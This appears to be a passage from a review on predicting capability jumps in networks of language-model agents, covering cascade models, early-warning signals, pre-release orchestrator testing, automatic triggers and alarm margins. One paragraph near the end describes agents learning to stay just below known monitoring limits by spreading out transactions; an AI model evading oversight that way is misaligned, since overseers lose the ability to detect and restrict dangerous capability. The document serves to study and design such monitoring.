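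Formulas for infinite networks should at least become more accurate as networks grow. *Indirect tipping* (2026) measured how large a committed minority must be to overturn a convention among language-model agents. In every model and pair of conventions tested, this critical mass approached the predicted value as the population grew.

### Predicting cascades from single agents

Baumann and Starnini (2026) made the most complete forecast of a tipping point in a network of language-model agents, in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*. They simulated a social network of 1,000 agents, all based on the small model mistral:7b. A few agents shared a political post at the start. Whenever more of an agent's contacts shared the post, the agent learned how many had shared it and decided whether to do the same.

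Before making any predictions, Baumann and Starnini questioned agents individually. They told an agent that m of the k accounts it followed supported a post, asked whether it would share the post, and repeated each question 200 times. They covered almost every value of k from 1 to 155, which took about two million queries per post.

Whether an agent shared a post depended on how many contacts it had, as well as the fraction of them that had shared it. When 2 of its 10 contacts (20%) had shared the post, the agent shared it at most 1% of the time. When 20 of 100 had, also 20%, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post.

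If f(m, k) is the chance that an agent says yes when m of its k contacts have shared, the chance that it has shared by then is

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] · [1 − f(2, k)] · … · [1 − f(m, k)]

because the agent gets a new chance with each additional sharer. If it says yes 20% of the time after one contact shares and 50% after two, then F(2, k) is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%.

Next, let q be the chance that a random link leads to an agent that has shared, and s the share of agents that start the cascade. Then

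q = s + (1 − s) · Σ w_k · A(k, q)

Here w_k is the chance that a random link leads to an agent with k contacts. A(k, q) is the average of F(m, k) when each of that agent's other contacts has shared with probability q. When the formula is applied repeatedly from q = 0, q rises until it settles at a value that gives the final size of the cascade. The tipping point is the value of s at which q no longer has a low value to settle at, so it rises to a much higher one.

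The table shows the predicted share of agents that have to start the cascade for it to reach half the network.

| Post | Random network, mean degree 2 | Random network, mean degree 5 | Network with hubs, mean degree about 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Migration must be limited." | 21.4% | 10.2% | 6.1% |
| "Migration must be stopped." | Over 30% | 21.1% | 13.3% |
| "The police should be defunded." | 18.7% | 13.5% | 9.9% |
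| "Everybody should have the right to own a gun." | 1.6% | 5.8% | 4.4% |

These predictions were close to the results of the full simulations, in which a language model made every decision. The tipping points for the four posts ranged from 5.9% to 20.6% on the denser random network and from 5.6% to 14.7% on the network with hubs. The post about the police spread slightly earlier than predicted. Cascade size changed discontinuously in both of these networks, but in the sparse network three of the four cascades grew smoothly with the number of initial sharers.

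Ignoring the number of contacts made the forecasts much worse. When Baumann and Starnini averaged the answers over all numbers of contacts and kept only the fraction that had shared, the predicted final size was wrong by 14 percentage points on average. In the network with hubs, this version predicted that at most 1% of agents could start a global cascade, but the true figure was several times higher. Part of the error came from weighting every number of contacts equally, which gave 94% of the weight to the 11% of agents with ten or more contacts. Better weighting roughly halved the error.

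Forecasts based on answers measured only in the largest group, with 155 contacts, were usually even worse. If agents responded to the fraction, every network tipped almost at once. If they responded to the count, the post hardly spread. This matters because several earlier forecasts of agents' collective behaviour used groups in which every agent faced the same situation.

The measurements also show how far a network is from tipping. A tiny group can start a global cascade only if each new sharer, on its own, prompts more than one other agent to share, on average. On the sparse network, this average was 0.79 for the post about guns and 0.03 to 0.33 for the others, which explains why only the post about guns could take off from 1.6% of agents. Forecasts are least reliable close to a tipping point. If each extra sharer leads to g more, a small error in the measured answers grows by a factor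 of 1/(1 − g), which is 2 at g = 0.5 and 100 at g = 0.99.

The agreement is less surprising given that the agents had no memory and saw only the post and two numbers, so the questions captured everything that could affect their decisions. Agents doing real work, however, read one another's arguments and remember earlier exchanges. El and colleagues forecast agents' next opinions in a richer setting, but they used a formula fitted to those same groups. Sharing a post is also not a capability. To forecast a capability, evaluators would have to measure how agents respond to correct and incorrect findings.

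### Early-warning signals

A system's fluctuations may show that a threshold is near when nobody knows the mechanism. Marten Scheffer and colleagues set out this idea in "Early-warning signals for critical transitions" (*Nature*, 2009). *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026), which reviews its use for fisheries and other shared resources, compares the system to a ball in a hollow. As a tipping point approaches, the hollow flattens and the ball takes longer to roll back after each push. Researchers call this slower recovery critical slowing down.

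In the simplest model, a fraction *a* of each deviation survives to the next time step, and a new random shock is added at each step. The correlation between successive deviations is then *a*, and their variance is proportional to 1/(1 − *a*²). As *a* rises from 0.5 to 0.9 to 0.99, the variance grows from about 1.3 to 5 to 50 times that of a single shock. An observer can track the correlation and the variance without knowing what is causing the change. *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026) derives the same pattern for disagreement among agents that are about to lose coordination, but only in theory.

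The signal appears only if the system's current state is losing stability. Sometimes a more stable state forms while the current one remains as stable as before, and a random disturbance then moves the system into the new state. Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Phase Transitions in Attention*, found such a transition in a simplified model of how a neural network learns to copy the previous word. With about 300 training examples, a second solution became as good as the first and then better, while the first remained stable. Fluctuations around the first solution would not have revealed that the second was about to overtake it.

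A sudden collapse can still give warning. In a fold bifurcation, the standard case for early-warning signals, the system's original state loses stability before the system drops. *Entropy Collapse* (2025) therefore goes too far when it argues, as a general rule, that collapse in intelligent systems never gives this kind of warning because it is always discontinuous.

A jump with an outside cause, such as a developer replacing the orchestrator, can't be predicted from earlier fluctuations either. A network that gains links quickly could also pass its critical point before anyone has collected enough data to see a trend.

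False alarms are also possible. In De Nobili's grids of agents, fluctuations in agreement peaked at a particular level of randomness in all three models, although none had a phase transition. In one model, the peak grew with the size of the grid at almost exactly the rate expected of a real transition, even though neighbours had almost no influence on one another. Outside AI, *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings* (2026) reports that the method failed in honey bee colonies.

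*Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test on AI agents. The researchers simulated communities of GPT-4o agents that worked in factories, shared or stole resources, and died if they had none left. They used prompts to strengthen or remove particular values in half of the agents. They then estimated how far a community's stable population was above the level at which it would collapse, and how strongly its population on one day correlated with its population on the next.

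| Value removed | Distance to collapse (number of agents) | Correlation from one day to the next |
|---|---|---|
| Tradition | 21.4 | 0.958 |
| None | 19.0 | 0.985 |
| Power | 11.2 | 0.989 |
| Benevolence | 5.4 | 0.993 |

The communities closest to collapse had the highest correlations, as the theory predicts. But a population that changes by only a few agents a day will have a high correlation even when it is not near collapse, and three of the four values are almost equal. Zhang and colleagues also compared runs after they had finished and did not issue warnings during them. Nobody appears to have used these signals to predict a jump in what a network of agents can do.

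### Testing new orchestrators before release

When a new protocol causes the jump, forecasters can best predict it by running an experiment. The agents already exist, so a developer can run them under the new orchestrator before releasing it. For example, an afternoon of testing would have shown how much better He and colleagues' agents did with forwarding than with a shared message board.

Such tests have to include large teams and the dangerous tasks themselves, but they can be short if the change is large. If a new orchestrator raises success on a dangerous task from almost nothing to 5%, 60 attempts have a 95% chance of producing at least one success.

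Testing every combination of orchestrator and agents is harder. A new orchestrator may work badly with today's agents and very well with next month's, so testers would have to retest whenever either changes. *Distributional AGI Safety* proposes that testers continually attack whole groups of agents, and that agents be recertified after important fixes. Extending the recertification rule to orchestrators would make sense, but it wouldn't cover agents that discover a better arrangement by themselves, as some of He and colleagues' groups did, or an orchestrator that somebody publishes without testing.

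### Automatic triggers

Tomašev and colleagues suggest that markets of agents should impose restrictions automatically when certain measurements cross a limit. Their examples of triggers include a sudden spike in benchmark success, an agent creating new agents too quickly, one group controlling a large share of the computing power, and rapid growth in transactions between agents or in the number of new tools. The restrictions could range from higher transaction costs for a few agents to a halt of the whole market.

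A spike in benchmark success is direct evidence of greater capability, but it appears only after the jump, and detecting it reliably requires a large benchmark. If a network's true success rate stays at 50% and evaluators give it 100 fresh tasks every week, its score will rise by ten points or more from one week to the next about four times a year by chance. An alarm set to go off at a 20-point weekly rise would very rarely be false, but it would usually miss a network that improves by 10 points a week. With 1,000 tasks a week, an alarm set at ten points would almost never be false.

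Tracking the creation of new agents could give earlier warning, but only if the network is below the threshold because it has too few agents. The number of partners per agent would be more informative, because most of the thresholds for connectivity and search depend on it, and it could be counted from transaction records. Tomašev and colleagues also want monitors to look for tightly connected groups that could be turning into an "intelligence core". This comes closer to measuring the structure behind a threshold, though they give no numerical limits for any of the triggers and acknowledge that many of their proposals still need development.

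Agents may also learn to stay just below a known limit, for example by spreading out their transactions. *Distributional AGI Safety* therefore recommends hidden limits that change over time. A monitor can also fail because of changes that aren't meant to evade it. Howe compared several warning rules in a separate experiment with image classifiers. The rule that best avoided false alarms gave 10,400 steps' notice under familiar conditions, but none after a change in the training method. A cruder signal still worked after the change, but gave more false alarms on runs that only looked promising.

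### Choosing a safety margin

An alarm's sensitivity should depend on how much a false alarm and a missed one would each cost. If a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, it is worth taking when the chance of that loss exceeds C/L. A halt that costs $1 million and would prevent a $50 million loss is justified when the probability is above 2%. A temporary speed limit that costs $10,000 and works equally well is justified above 0.02%. This favours imposing cheap restrictions early and keeping an expensive halt in reserve, although people start to ignore alarms that are often false.

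The alarm also has to leave enough time to act. Suppose a network's mean degree grows by 0.1 a month, evaluators test it every three months, and a response takes another month. The mean degree can then rise by 0.4 in the four months from one test to the end of the response to the next. If measurements may be off by 0.1, the alarm should go off at least 0.5 below the mean degree at which the network becomes dangerous.

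Suppose the danger point is a 10% success rate on some harmful task, and success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve. The table compares a gradual curve with one ten times as steep.

| | Gradual curve | Steep curve |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in mean degree that takes success from 1% to 10% | 1.2 | 0.12 |
| Time this takes | 12 months | 5 weeks |
| Success rate when the alarm should go off | 4% | 0.0005% |

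On the gradual curve, evaluators could monitor the success rate and act when it reached 4%. On the steep curve, they would have to act when the network succeeded five times in a million attempts, a rate no ordinary test would detect. They would need to base the alarm on mean degree instead, or test far more often. With weekly tests and a one-week response, they would have time to act after success reached 1%, even on the steep curve.

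The calculation assumes that evaluators know which mean degree is dangerous. If their estimate could be wrong by 2, the margin has to grow by 2, which matters far more than the interval between tests. If a new orchestrator could raise the network's mean degree past the dangerous level in a day, only a test before release would leave any margin.
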